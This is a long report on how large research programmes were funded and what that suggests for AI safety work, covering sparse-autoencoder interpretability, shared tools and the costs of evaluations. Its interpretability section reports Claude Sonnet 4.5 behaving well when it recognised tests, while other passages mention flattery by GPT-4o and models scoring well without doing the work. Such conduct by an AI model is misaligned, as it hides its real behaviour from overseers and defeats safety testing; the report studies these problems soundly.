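The Human Brain Project had spent about €607 million when it ended in September 2023, including €406 million from the EU. Its members produced detailed maps of the brain, models that may help surgeons plan epilepsy operations, and EBRAINS, a collection of data and software that other neuroscientists can use. They did not simulate a human brain. Yves Frégnac, a neuroscientist who had taken part, told *Nature* that the results were fragmented. Supporters pointed to EBRAINS as a lasting achievement.

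The project therefore failed only in part, and its most useful products were the kind of shared infrastructure the mediators had recommended. European neuroscientists might have achieved more by spending the €607 million on ordinary grants, but no one can test this. The United States started its own BRAIN Initiative in 2013 and funded it mainly through competitive grants, many of them for new ways to measure brain activity. The American programme never depended on one laboratory's plan, but it also had a larger budget, which makes the two hard to compare.

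### The Protein Data Bank, CASP and AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. For decades, scientists found these shapes through slow laboratory work. In 1971 they set up the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the results, which began with seven structures. Journals and funders later required researchers to deposit their structures when they published.

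Thousands of laboratories, rather than a central programme, chose which proteins to study. They mostly used ordinary grants and coordinated only on where to put the results and in what format. By 2020 their shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, held about 170,000 structures. Replacing them would cost about $17 billion, based on a common rough estimate of $100,000 each.

CASP, a contest founded in 1994, added a common test for methods of predicting protein shapes. Every two years, its organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have recently found or will soon find but have not released. Teams receive only the amino-acid sequences and submit predicted shapes. Independent assessors compare these with the measured shapes and score each prediction from 0 to 100. Because the measured shapes are unreleased, teams cannot tune their methods to match them.

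For years, the best teams scored around 40 on the hardest proteins. AlphaFold, a system from the AI company DeepMind, reached almost 60 in 2018. In 2020, a redesigned version scored 87 on the hardest proteins and a median of 92 across all the proteins tested, close to the accuracy of laboratory methods.

The breakthrough came from a well-funded company team, but DeepMind trained its system on data from a public archive and would have had very little to train on without it. The team could also show that the system worked by entering an independent contest. An academic group led by David Baker released a system that was nearly as accurate in 2021, after DeepMind had outlined its approach. Because the archive and the contest already existed, other researchers would probably have solved much of the problem without DeepMind, perhaps a few years later.

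This case is better evidence that shared data are valuable than that they produce results quickly, since almost 50 years passed between the first deposits and AlphaFold's success. The archive's founders could not have promised a funder anything like AlphaFold, but the prospect of making structures easier to find and reuse was enough to justify the archive's modest running cost.

### What distinguished the successes?

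Spending is a poor guide to results, as the Human Brain Project cost more than 200 times as much as RECOVERY. Team size does not explain the results either, because radar was the only success that clearly needed thousands of people in one organisation. The genome laboratories, the hospitals in RECOVERY and the contributors to the Protein Data Bank remained separate but followed common rules about data and measurement. Their record is stronger evidence for coordination than for very large grants.

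Success was also easier to recognise in these programmes. Engineers could check whether a radar set detected aircraft, and RECOVERY's researchers could count deaths. Clear results helped managers correct mistakes, as when RECOVERY stopped testing drugs that did not work. The Human Brain Project had no agreed test of this kind, so its critics had to resort to a public letter.

Giving a programme a precise goal is not enough to make it succeed. A clear goal is often a sign that a field already understands its problem. By 1990 biologists knew what a genome was and how to read parts of it, but in 2013 neuroscientists did not know which features of a brain a simulation had to reproduce. Markram's promise was fairly precise, but that did not make it achievable. The founders of focused research organisations also found, on a smaller scale, that nobody could forecast the right milestones years ahead.

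### Survivorship bias

Four of these five programmes succeeded, but they are not a reliable guide to how often large programmes succeed, because people remember and study the successes and forget most of the failures. Suppose governments start 20 large programmes, four succeed, and historians write only about those four and one notorious failure. Their readers would see a success rate of 80%, when the true rate was 20%.

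Platform trials are one of the few types of coordinated programme that someone has assessed as a group. BioCentury's *Mastering master protocols* analysed 16 COVID-19 studies that used a master protocol, a single plan for testing several treatments. It concluded that, apart from RECOVERY and REMAP-CAP, most did not deliver the rapid, efficient results their designers had hoped for. Copying RECOVERY's design was evidently not enough to match its results, and its simple forms, national health records and large number of hospitals may have mattered at least as much.

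A success rate of two in 16 could still be better than that of small trials. Woodcock's figure of 5% implies that only about one in 20 trials could give a reliable answer, and fewer would have found a useful drug. But the two counts use different standards, and a platform trial usually costs more than a small one, so we can't tell from them which approach gave better value.

The same bias affects the case for small grants. People hear about the discoveries that obscure scientists made with little money, but rarely about the thousands of small projects that led nowhere. A fair comparison would list all the large and small projects that funders approved in a given year and follow both groups. Outside a few narrow areas such as drug trials, nobody seems to have done this for programmes on the scale of the genome project.

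### Which parts of AI safety resemble these cases?

Measurement and data collection are the parts of AI safety most similar to genome sequencing. If funders wanted to know how every major AI model performs on the same 500 safety tests, teams could divide up the models, publish results as they obtained them and easily see what remained to be done. More money would speed up this work fairly predictably, as long as the teams had access to the models.

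However, AI companies release new models every few months, whereas the genome hardly changed while scientists were sequencing it. The teams would have to keep repeating the tests and replacing those that had become too easy. They also could not always follow the Bermuda rule, because detailed results on whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon might be useful to a person trying to make one. Funders would have to accept some of the drawbacks of secrecy that Gross found in wartime research, or share the data only with trusted groups.

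Comparing safeguards is more like testing drugs. If ten groups each test their own safeguard on a different model and measure success in different ways, a company cannot tell which one to use. The groups could instead agree on the same models, attacks and measures, compare every safeguard with a common baseline, and drop the weakest along the way. They would rarely face RECOVERY's shortage of patients, because a researcher can often repeat a test on an AI model thousands of times at low cost. The main benefit would be results that other people could compare, and an agreed protocol would provide much of that without a very large grant.

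A contest like CASP requires answers that the organisers know and the contestants do not. Interpretability researchers can create such answers by planting flaws in models for other teams to find. But a tool that finds planted flaws might miss those that arise naturally, so the contest would be a less reliable guide than CASP, where the answers came from real proteins.

Like OSRD's projects, safeguards for models that companies will release soon are urgent, and engineers can do much of the work with existing knowledge. But the armed services wanted better radar, whereas an AI company may not want a safeguard that delays a release or makes its product less useful. A funder who pays for a working safeguard therefore cannot assume that anyone will adopt it.

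Research on aligning AI systems more capable than people has more in common with the early Human Brain Project. Researchers disagree about what a solution would look like, and they have no set of correct answers for checking whether a very capable system is honest. A funder that gave one team $1 billion to solve alignment in five years might be unable to tell in the third year whether the team was on course.

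That is a reason to be careful about how a large alignment organisation is run, but it does not rule one out. Resolution has several lines of research and directors who control their own areas, so it depends less on a single idea than the Human Brain Project did at first. Its funder should still ask who can move money away from a failing line of research, and whether that person has a stake in continuing it.

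Some alignment problems may become easier to divide as researchers develop better tests. Funders can pay for useful data before those tests exist. The Protein Data Bank, for example, had been collecting protein structures for 23 years when CASP began testing structure predictions. But funding for a large coordinated attempt on a single target is likely to achieve more once researchers can agree on what counts as success.

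## Has interpretability moved faster with large teams and shared tools?

Small outside groups and large company teams have both worked on sparse autoencoders, which split a neural network's internal activity into separate parts that people can try to understand. Because their budgets were very different, this work is the closest thing within AI safety research to a test of how funding affects pace. A small group published the method about as early as a large company did. Companies then applied it to far bigger models than most outsiders could study, but it is less clear that this did much for safety.

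### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model handles text in short pieces called tokens, and each layer represents a token as a list of numbers called activations. A single number often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes the model harder to understand. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that the model represents each concept as a particular combination of numbers and that these combinations overlap. This allows the model to represent more concepts than there are numbers in the list. The overlap causes little confusion as long as only a few concepts are active at once.

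Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, tried to recover the separate concepts in Pythia-70M, a small public model, and in a larger model from the same family. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the model on a large amount of text and record its activations. In Pythia-70M, each token gives a list of 512 numbers.
2. Use a second, much smaller network to turn that list into a longer one in which most entries are zero. Each entry shows how strongly one "feature" is present. If there are twice as many features as activations, the new list has 1,024 entries.
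3. Rebuild the original 512 numbers from the few features that are active.
4. Adjust the second network until it can rebuild the activations accurately from only a few features.

If x is the list of activations and c the list of features, the second network calculates

c = ReLU(Mx + b) and x̂ = Mᵀc

where x̂ is the rebuilt list, M is a table with one row for each feature, b is a list of adjustable offsets, and ReLU changes negative numbers to zero. Training searches for the M and b that give the lowest average value of

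‖x − x̂‖² + α · Σ|cᵢ|

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activations, and the second is a penalty for using features. A larger α leaves fewer features active for each token, which makes the features easier to interpret but makes the rebuilt activations less accurate.

Researchers still have to work out what each feature represents. One feature in the Pythia experiments responded almost only to apostrophes. When Cunningham and colleagues removed it, the model became less likely to predict an "s" after an apostrophe, as in "let's".

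They also had a language model describe each feature from examples, then use the description to predict where the feature would be active in other text. In the early layers these predictions were much better for features than for individual activations, but by the last layer the advantage had almost disappeared. Even a good score may not show that a feature reflects something the network learned. According to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), measures of this kind cannot distinguish a trained network from one with random weights.

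### Two papers in 2023

The Pythia paper appeared in September 2023. Its five authors came from several small organisations, including EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds open models, and MATS, a training programme that pairs new researchers with mentors. They relied on grants and donated computing. The following month, Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Trenton Bricken and more than 20 colleagues. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledges that others discovered the method in parallel.

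Both teams experimented on small models and adapted an existing technique from signal processing, so the first step didn't need a large team or budget. If either team had dropped out, the field would still have had the method within weeks.

Survivorship bias applies here too, so this one success does not show that small groups are generally better at finding new methods.

### Scaling up, and the cost of Gemma Scope

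In 2024 Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and found more than 30 million features. Strengthening one of them produced a version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge in unrelated conversations. OpenAI published its own scaling study the same year. Outside researchers had trouble building on either project because both companies kept their models' weights private.

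Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained more than 400 sparse autoencoders and released them for anyone to use (*Gemma Scope*, 2024). The set covers every layer of two public Gemma 2 models and selected layers of a third. The work took over 20% as much computing as training GPT-3, OpenAI's large 2020 model, and the recorded activations filled about 20 pebibytes of disk space (roughly 22,500 terabytes).

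This would have cost an outsider roughly $660,000 in computing and storage. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and a fifth of that is 6 × 10²². If a rented chip performs 2 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2.50 an hour, the computing comes to about $210,000. Disks at $20 a terabyte would add $450,000. The total leaves out salaries, electricity and failed attempts, and different prices could easily halve or double it.

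That cost is slightly more than the average Alignment Project grant, so a typical university group could not have paid it from one award. Coefficient Giving could have paid it many times over, but a donor would also have had to find the engineers. Training a single autoencoder on the medium-sized Gemma model without delays required reading more than a gibibyte of data per second, and Lieberum and colleagues built a system of shared servers to supply many training runs at once. Few groups outside the companies had engineers with experience of such work.

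Google released a successor, Gemma Scope 2, in 2025. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes it as covering the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Researchers elsewhere have continued to use and revise sparse autoencoders. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) cites studies that apply them to document search, reasoning, models' refusals and the removal of dangerous knowledge. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) tries to explain features using the network's weights instead of the text that activates them.

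### Shared tools

Gemma Scope saved outside groups the cost of training autoencoders, but they still needed computers large enough to run the models. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of memory, or at least 13 of the 80-gigabyte chips found in well-equipped laboratories. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) lets researchers share computers of this size. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave Northeastern University $9 million to build it, as the university's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to ‘democratize’ artificial intelligence* (2024) announced that May.

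*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers can experiment on a large model that is already running on NDIF. A researcher uses an ordinary computer to write an experiment, such as increasing the activity of three neurons to see whether the model's answer changes. NNsight, a free software library, turns the experiment into instructions and sends them to NDIF, which returns only the results the researcher asked for. Several people can experiment on the same copy of a model at once without affecting one another's work.

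NDIF hosts models as large as Llama 3.1 405B, which very few university groups could run alone. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* reports use by more than 100 universities and laboratories and more than 1,000 research citations. At that level of use, the whole grant comes to less than $90,000 per institution, about a quarter of the average Schmidt Sciences award. However, these are NDIF's own counts, and some of the citations may have little to do with the shared computers, since researchers can also run NNsight on their own machines.

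NDIF is also still being built. HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models* shows that NSF had committed $6.2 million of the money by August 2025 and that the project runs until April 2028. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* (2026), a progress report on a national computing programme, describes most of NDIF's benefits in the future tense.

Neuronpedia, announced in March 2024, is a website for exploring features. It hosts a demonstration of Gemma Scope, so a student with no computing budget can look up a feature and see which texts activate it.

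A third set of tools traces circuits, the chains of features through which a model reaches an answer. For example, when someone asks Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which helps activate "Austin". In May 2025 Anthropic released open-source software that diagrams these chains for public models, and Neuronpedia lets people view and share the diagrams. Outside groups could then try a method Anthropic had first developed on its own private models.

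None of these tools gives outsiders access to the most capable private models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues believe companies could offer an NDIF-style service without revealing their weights, but the companies would have to agree.

### What Google DeepMind learned from sparse autoencoders

In March 2025, seven months after releasing Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's researchers announced that they were giving sparse autoencoders lower priority. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that one of the disappointing results behind the decision was that a simple baseline method detected harmful intent in users' messages better than the autoencoders did.

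Google DeepMind's team gave a fuller explanation in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a late 2025 essay. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activations from a given number of features. The scores improved, but the researchers did not know how accurate an autoencoder had to be or what a better score meant. They felt that in the six months after Anthropic's 2023 paper they had learned little about how promising the method was.

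The team learned much more by trying sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built from a few features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly wrong. Attempts to remove selected knowledge from models also went poorly. The method was better at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as signs inside a model of whether it had learned any facts about a particular person or thing. The team concluded that sparse autoencoders were useful, but not enough to justify the effort the field was putting into them.

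Google DeepMind's example of a better approach comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour appeared to fall to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on two contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with awareness of being tested. When they subtracted that direction while the model was running, the rate rose to about 8%. According to DeepMind, sparse autoencoders did no better than this much simpler technique.

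The comparison is evidence against the idea that more computing leads directly to better safety tools. It does not favour small outside groups either, because they could not have altered Sonnet 4.5's activations, however cheap the technique was. Access to the model and skill in choosing a useful problem mattered more than the cost of the experiment.

DeepMind's experience also resembles that of the early Human Brain Project. DeepMind's large computing budget let it train autoencoders quickly, but it had no good test of whether they were bringing it closer to its goal. Lieberum and colleagues had themselves noted that researchers did not agree on how to measure an autoencoder's quality. A funder could have paid for a few practical tests on a small set of autoencoders before anyone trained 400 of them, although the full set had other uses.

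Free tools can also narrow the range of methods that researchers use. After Gemma Scope and Neuronpedia made sparse autoencoders cheap to use, researchers with little money had a good reason to choose them over methods that required new software. This drawback does not outweigh the benefits of sharing tools, but it is a reason to fund tools for several competing methods.

### The dispute over interpretability's returns

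Some critics think the whole field has received too much attention. The best-known version of this argument, a May 2025 article in AI Frontiers, is about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a model by identifying the parts responsible for each task. The article describes the returns over more than a decade as "roughly nonexistent".

The article's main theoretical objection is that advanced models take up terabytes, and nobody could compress one into an explanation short enough for a person to follow without leaving out rare cases, where failures are often dangerous. The article also lists earlier methods that looked promising until researchers checked them. Saliency maps, which are supposed to highlight the parts of an image that influenced a model's decision, barely changed when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values. A DeepMind team spent months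 finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task, but those parts performed worse when the question format changed slightly.

The theoretical objection is strongest against complete explanations of a model. It does not rule out partial ones, and Anthropic's researchers had only a partial explanation when they corrected the Sonnet 4.5 tests. The list of failures is more worrying, but it does not show what a larger budget would achieve. It also comes from an advocate of a rival approach, representation engineering, which studies patterns across many neurons instead of individual parts. The Sonnet 4.5 technique is similar to representation engineering, so its success gives that approach some support.

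In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts (2025) answers sceptics of the field in general with several cases where studying the inside of a network led to a better one, including a 2013 image classifier that set a new standard. These cases improved AI capabilities, but Potts concedes that he has no success story for safety. When a version of GPT-4o began to flatter users excessively, OpenAI found the problem by observing the model's behaviour, and as far as the public knows, interpretability played no part in finding or fixing it.

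Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on behavioural tests in the near term but also invest seriously in interpretability, because he expects those tests to start failing. After his essay, this happened with Sonnet 4.5, and researchers partly repaired the tests by manipulating the model's activations.

Amodei argued for more investment in interpretability in April 2025, and the AI Frontiers article responded to him a month later. He would bet that interpretability will become a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced models within five to ten years, but he worries that extremely capable AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic therefore aims to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. As evidence of progress, he describes an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others tried to find it. More than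 one team found the flaw, and some of the successful teams used interpretability tools.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. AI Frontiers looks at the average return on past work, while Amodei is arguing about the return on additional funding. Additional funding could be well spent despite past failures if the methods have recently become good enough to use, but the evidence that they have is thin. It consists mainly of a few exercises and audits in which interpretability was one of several tools, and much of it comes from Anthropic, which plans to sell products based on this research.

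### Was computing power the constraint?

Researchers disagreed about the value of scale before sparse autoencoders became popular. *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, a 2021 response to a request for interpretability proposals from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), argued that a lack of understanding was holding the field back. It argued that researchers almost never had a good explanation of even a small piece of a network, so they had no good methods that needed scaling up.

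The response recommended choosing a small part of a network and understanding it well enough to replace it. In one experiment, researchers had switched off a group of neurons that detect curves in images, which reduced the model's accuracy by 3.3%. Substituting a hand-written curve detector recovered about half of the loss. The response suggested completing this replacement before moving to harder neurons. It also predicted that people who learned to do such work well could later automate it for large models at an affordable cost.

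The history of sparse autoencoders partly supports this view. The original idea came from experiments on small models, which almost any funder could have afforded. But researchers needed larger models to find out whether the method worked on behaviour that matters for safety, such as recognising a test, which a model as small as Pythia-70M cannot do. Money for computing was therefore more useful after 2023 than it would have been in 2021.

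Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues see a stronger role for computing. They examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those since February 2023 studied models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives about 25%. Much better public models were available by then, so Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspect that engineering and equipment were holding researchers back. That is plausible, but some researchers may have preferred small models for the reasons given in the 2021 response. The case that computing was the constraint will be stronger if many more researchers move to large models now that NDIF offers access.

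### Twenty grants of $100,000

A 2023 dispute about Redwood Research, which worked on interpretability before it became known for AI control, raised the choice between one large grant and many small ones. A defender of Redwood could not see how else to spend $20 million to get more good interpretability research. Critics suggested giving 20 early-career researchers about $100,000 each for a year, with a list of important problems and a monthly call with a mentor. Funders would then hire those who had done well or give them more money. The plan followed the same logic as Nelson's staged research, and its first stage would have cost about $2 million.

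The critics also wanted more money for established academics. They complained that Open Philanthropy had given nothing to Potts and had given David Bau, a professor at Northeastern, about a tenth of what it gave Redwood.

An interpretability researcher who mentored newcomers replied that these were decent ideas but that a lack of money was not what prevented them. Somebody had to run the programme, and it was unclear whether beginners would do good work with so little guidance. Monthly one-hour calls with 20 beginners would take a mentor only 20 hours a month, but weekly calls would take about 87, more than half of a full-time job. The researcher added that a funder who gave less to Redwood would not automatically have the staff to evaluate professors or run a new scheme.

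Nobody tried the two options side by side. The 2023 sparse autoencoder paper shows that small grants can produce important work when new researchers have good mentors, as some of its authors did through MATS. The paper is consistent with both positions, because the critics' scheme included mentoring and the only doubt raised in the reply was whether there would be enough of it.

The reply was probably too pessimistic in arguing that a university laboratory would struggle to spend more than about $1 million productively on interpretability. A year later Bau won the NDIF grant, worth an average of $2.25 million a year, for shared computing, software and training. The critics' small grants would not have paid for that, so the example supports more generous funding for academics, but not small grants in particular.

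### Government and private money

Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) have since asked the US government for more support. In *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, they call for sustained funding for NDIF and similar projects, dedicated computing for interpretability, and a federal working group on technical standards. They argue that American companies' secrecy pushes researchers towards Chinese models. In March 2025, when they wrote, research on the internals of reasoning models centred on DeepSeek R1 because OpenAI offered no comparable access to its own models. Bau and Tom McGrath have an interest in the outcome, since Bau directs NDIF and McGrath co-founded Goodfire, an interpretability company.

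The access standard may be their most useful proposal. If companies adopted NDIF's method, groups with small grants could study private models.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends grants and prizes through agencies such as NSF and DARPA, joint research with companies, and a preference for interpretable AI in government purchasing. AI Forge already provides some grants of this kind. The purchasing preference would be harder to introduce because officials would need a way to rank systems by interpretability. This is currently difficult, according to the memo, and DeepMind's trouble judging its own autoencoders suggests that officials would struggle too.

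Private investors have also funded interpretability research. Goodfire raised $50 million in April 2025 from investors including Anthropic. Its researchers produced *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), which studies what happens as autoencoders grow. One author had an NSF fellowship, so public money also contributed.

A company like Goodfire can hire engineers and buy computing power without waiting for a grant, but it needs paying customers. Some of its partners are medical organisations that want to learn about biology from the inner workings of AI models. Amodei expects demand from lenders and others who must explain their decisions. Tools made for these customers may also help safety researchers. Investors have much less reason to fund a method that would mainly be used to show that a company should delay its next model.

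## Who pays for evaluations and shared infrastructure?

A good evaluation is hard to fund because many people can use it at once. Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to exclude people who have not paid. Free software for running evaluations is a public good, and so is a published test result that regulators, journalists and rival companies can all read.

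Suppose ten research groups would each gain $300,000 from a new test suite that costs $1 million. A group that built it alone would lose $700,000, so none does, although the ten together would gain $3 million. In *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954), the economist Paul Samuelson showed that the right amount of a public good depends on the sum of everyone's benefits. The groups should keep enlarging the suite until

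MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MB₁₀ = MC

where MB₁ is what the first group gains from the last task added, and so on, and MC is what that task costs. If another task costs $20,000 and is worth $3,000 to each group, the suite should include it, because the combined gain is $30,000. Any single group would compare its own $3,000 with the $20,000 bill and refuse.

The groups could split the $1 million equally, and each would still come out $200,000 ahead. But a group that expects the other nine to go ahead without it does better by not paying, since it then keeps the full $300,000 benefit. This problem is harder than the earlier one with the interpretability tool and its dataset, where each funder wanted to pay once it expected the other to. As few as four groups could cover the cost at $250,000 each, but every group would rather be one of the six that don't pay.

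A contract that takes effect only if all ten sign would remove the temptation. A large funder that cares about the whole field could also pay the $1 million and count the $3 million as its return. Charging users is a worse option. A fee of $150,000 would cover the cost if seven groups paid, but it would exclude any group that valued the suite at less than that, even though giving that group access costs almost nothing.

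Publishing a test suite can ruin it, so it is not a pure public good. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, has asked people who write tasks for it to keep those tasks off the public web, because they might end up in training data and a model could then pass by remembering the answers. Evaluators therefore often publish the results but keep many of the questions private.

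### What long tasks cost

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. Its researchers introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, run AI models on the same tasks, and fit a curve that can be written as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

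Here t is the time a person needs for a task, P(t) is the model's chance of completing it, and β describes how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the model's chance is 50%.

Estimating h requires tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes, and by early 2026 METR was running out of tasks that models failed. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR had just expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the months to February, already describes the larger suite as nearly saturated. METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

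In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer.

Long tasks are expensive mainly because skilled people have to do them. METR's contractors average about five years of relevant experience, and some of their attempts fail. METR's job advertisement, *Contractor Software Engineers*, offers $100 an hour plus bonuses. Until November 2024, METR also paid outsiders to design tasks, at $300 for each hour a professional would need to complete them. Its call for tasks, *Bounty*, asked for work that a contractor would charge at least $1,000, and ideally more than $5,000, to do.

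The table uses these rates to estimate the cost of one new task. The estimate assumes six human attempts, of which perhaps half succeed, and one trial run to find faults. It also assumes that labour costs $150 an hour, the rate METR assumed for skilled work in a 2026 experiment, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

| Item | Per hour of task length | 16-hour task | 160-hour task |
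|---|---|---|---|
| Design | $300 | $4,800 | $48,000 |
| Six human attempts | $900 | $14,400 | $144,000 |
| Trial run | $150 | $2,400 | $24,000 |
| **Total** | **$1,350** | **$21,600** | **$216,000** |

A hundred 16-hour tasks would therefore cost about $2.2 million, and a hundred tasks that each take a working month would cost about $22 million. The real cost would be higher, because the estimate excludes METR's staff, recruitment and unusable tasks. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, tasks also have to become eight times longer each year to remain difficult, and the cost of each one rises in proportion.

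Each attempt at a month-long task takes at least a month, however large the budget. Volunteers may also become harder to find. In a separate METR study of how much AI speeds up programmers, some developers declined to take part or held back some of their work because they expected AI to speed it up.

METR can save money by estimating how long a task takes people instead of timing them, as it did for 26 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%, and that counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Estimates may therefore be good enough for measuring the trend, but they are riskier when a company or regulator has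 to decide whether a particular model has crossed a threshold.

Running the tests costs money too. METR makes six attempts at each task and checks suspicious runs for cheating by hand, so evaluating one model typically takes one to two weeks. It has skipped some major releases because its capacity is limited. In the 2026 experiment, in which AI models were asked to speed up the training of a small language model, each run could cost up to $10,000. Six runs on each of 100 such tasks would cost up to $6 million per model, though ordinary software tasks need far less computing.

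METR published newer measurements in November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one new task, models had to design AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Evaluators therefore cannot yet expect AI to design their tests for them. Open-ended tasks may also cost more to mark, because a person often has to judge the answers.

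### Keeping tests in working order

A test suite needs repairs after it is finished. When METR enlarged its suite in January, it removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and revised another 53, or 40% in all. Some had confusing instructions or faulty scoring, and others let a model get a high score without doing the work. METR had published its first results from the suite only ten months earlier.

FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI launched in late 2024, went longer without a full correction. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, published in June 2026, describes an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. By then, companies had been quoting FrontierMath scores for about a year and a half.

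OpenAI worked with software developers in 2024 to screen SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, but the set still had faults. In February 2026, OpenAI announced the results of an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems (16% of the whole set), had tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Because the faulty tests lower scores and the training exposure raises them, nobody could correct an old score by simply adding or subtracting a few points.

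Maintaining an evaluation suite is probably cheap compared with the damage done by faulty tasks. If 40% of the tasks need repairs, and each repair costs a quarter of what the task cost to build, the repairs cost 10% as much as building the suite. But repairing a test often earns less credit than launching a new one, and every user would rather someone else did the checking. A funder could reserve part of each grant for an audit and pay someone other than the test's creators to do it.

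### Five ways of paying

Governments, philanthropists and companies have tried to fill this gap. The table compares five arrangements. The pound figure is converted at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its Alignment Project donation.

| Arrangement | Commitment | Rough amount per year | Who controls its future? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £66M a year | $88M | British government |
| Nvidia's pledge | $250M of computing over five years | $50M, in computing | Nvidia |
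| Grant to Epoch AI | $68M over three years | $23M | Coefficient Giving |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10M since late 2023 | $5M while active | AI companies and philanthropic partners |
| AI Forge | Up to $1.5M per project for one year | Total unknown | US government agencies |

UK AISI has the largest budget, £66 million according to its website, but that covers all its work, including confidential tests of unreleased models. Its clearest contribution to shared infrastructure is Inspect, free software that gives an AI model a task and the tools to attempt it, then records the score. METR switched from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect for its January 2026 measurements. If 20 groups each avoided employing an engineer at $250,000 a year to maintain such software, Inspect would save them $5 million a year in total, but few groups would have a reason to build it for all the others.

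A government can keep paying for software that earns no money, but it can also change its priorities. In 2025, the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its focus to serious risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. Inspect is less exposed to such decisions than the institute's staff are, because others could maintain the code if the government stopped.

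Epoch AI publishes data on AI progress that anyone can use, and its *METR Time Horizons* page shows METR's results alongside other benchmarks. Coefficient Giving says its three-year grant more than doubles the support it gave Epoch over the previous four years. Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity and expanding its benchmarking. A three-year commitment suits this work because a series of measurements is most useful when the same people maintain it for years.

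The grant also makes Epoch more dependent on one donor, though relying on AI companies causes problems too. OpenAI paid for most of the original FrontierMath problems and had access to many of them, and critics objected when this became widely known in early 2025. Philanthropic money makes it easier for Epoch to refuse such arrangements.

The AI Safety Fund is the closest the ten groups come to sharing costs. In the fund's latest round, the Frontier Model Forum announced 11 grants worth more than $5 million, an average of about $460,000 each. The grants fund evaluations of biological and cyber risks, among other projects. More than 100 groups applied, so the fund was not short of proposals.

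Four of the world's richest technology companies could easily have paid for more of those proposals. A few large beneficiaries should find it easier to share a cost than thousands of small ones. But each company could still leave the funding to the others, and a good evaluation may embarrass a company that helped pay for it. The fund also depended on the Meridian Institute to run it until the institute announced its closure in June 2025. The Forum then took over, but the fund now seems to be winding down.

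DARPA (2026) intends AI Forge, its joint programme for universities, to complement commercial research rather than duplicate it, and to create ways for AI companies to invest in the same questions later. NSF's *AI Forge* describes the work as precompetitive, meaning that rival companies can all build on it. According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, teams should release their results under permissive open-source licences, and the programme budgets for computing separately from the $1.5 million for salaries and other costs.

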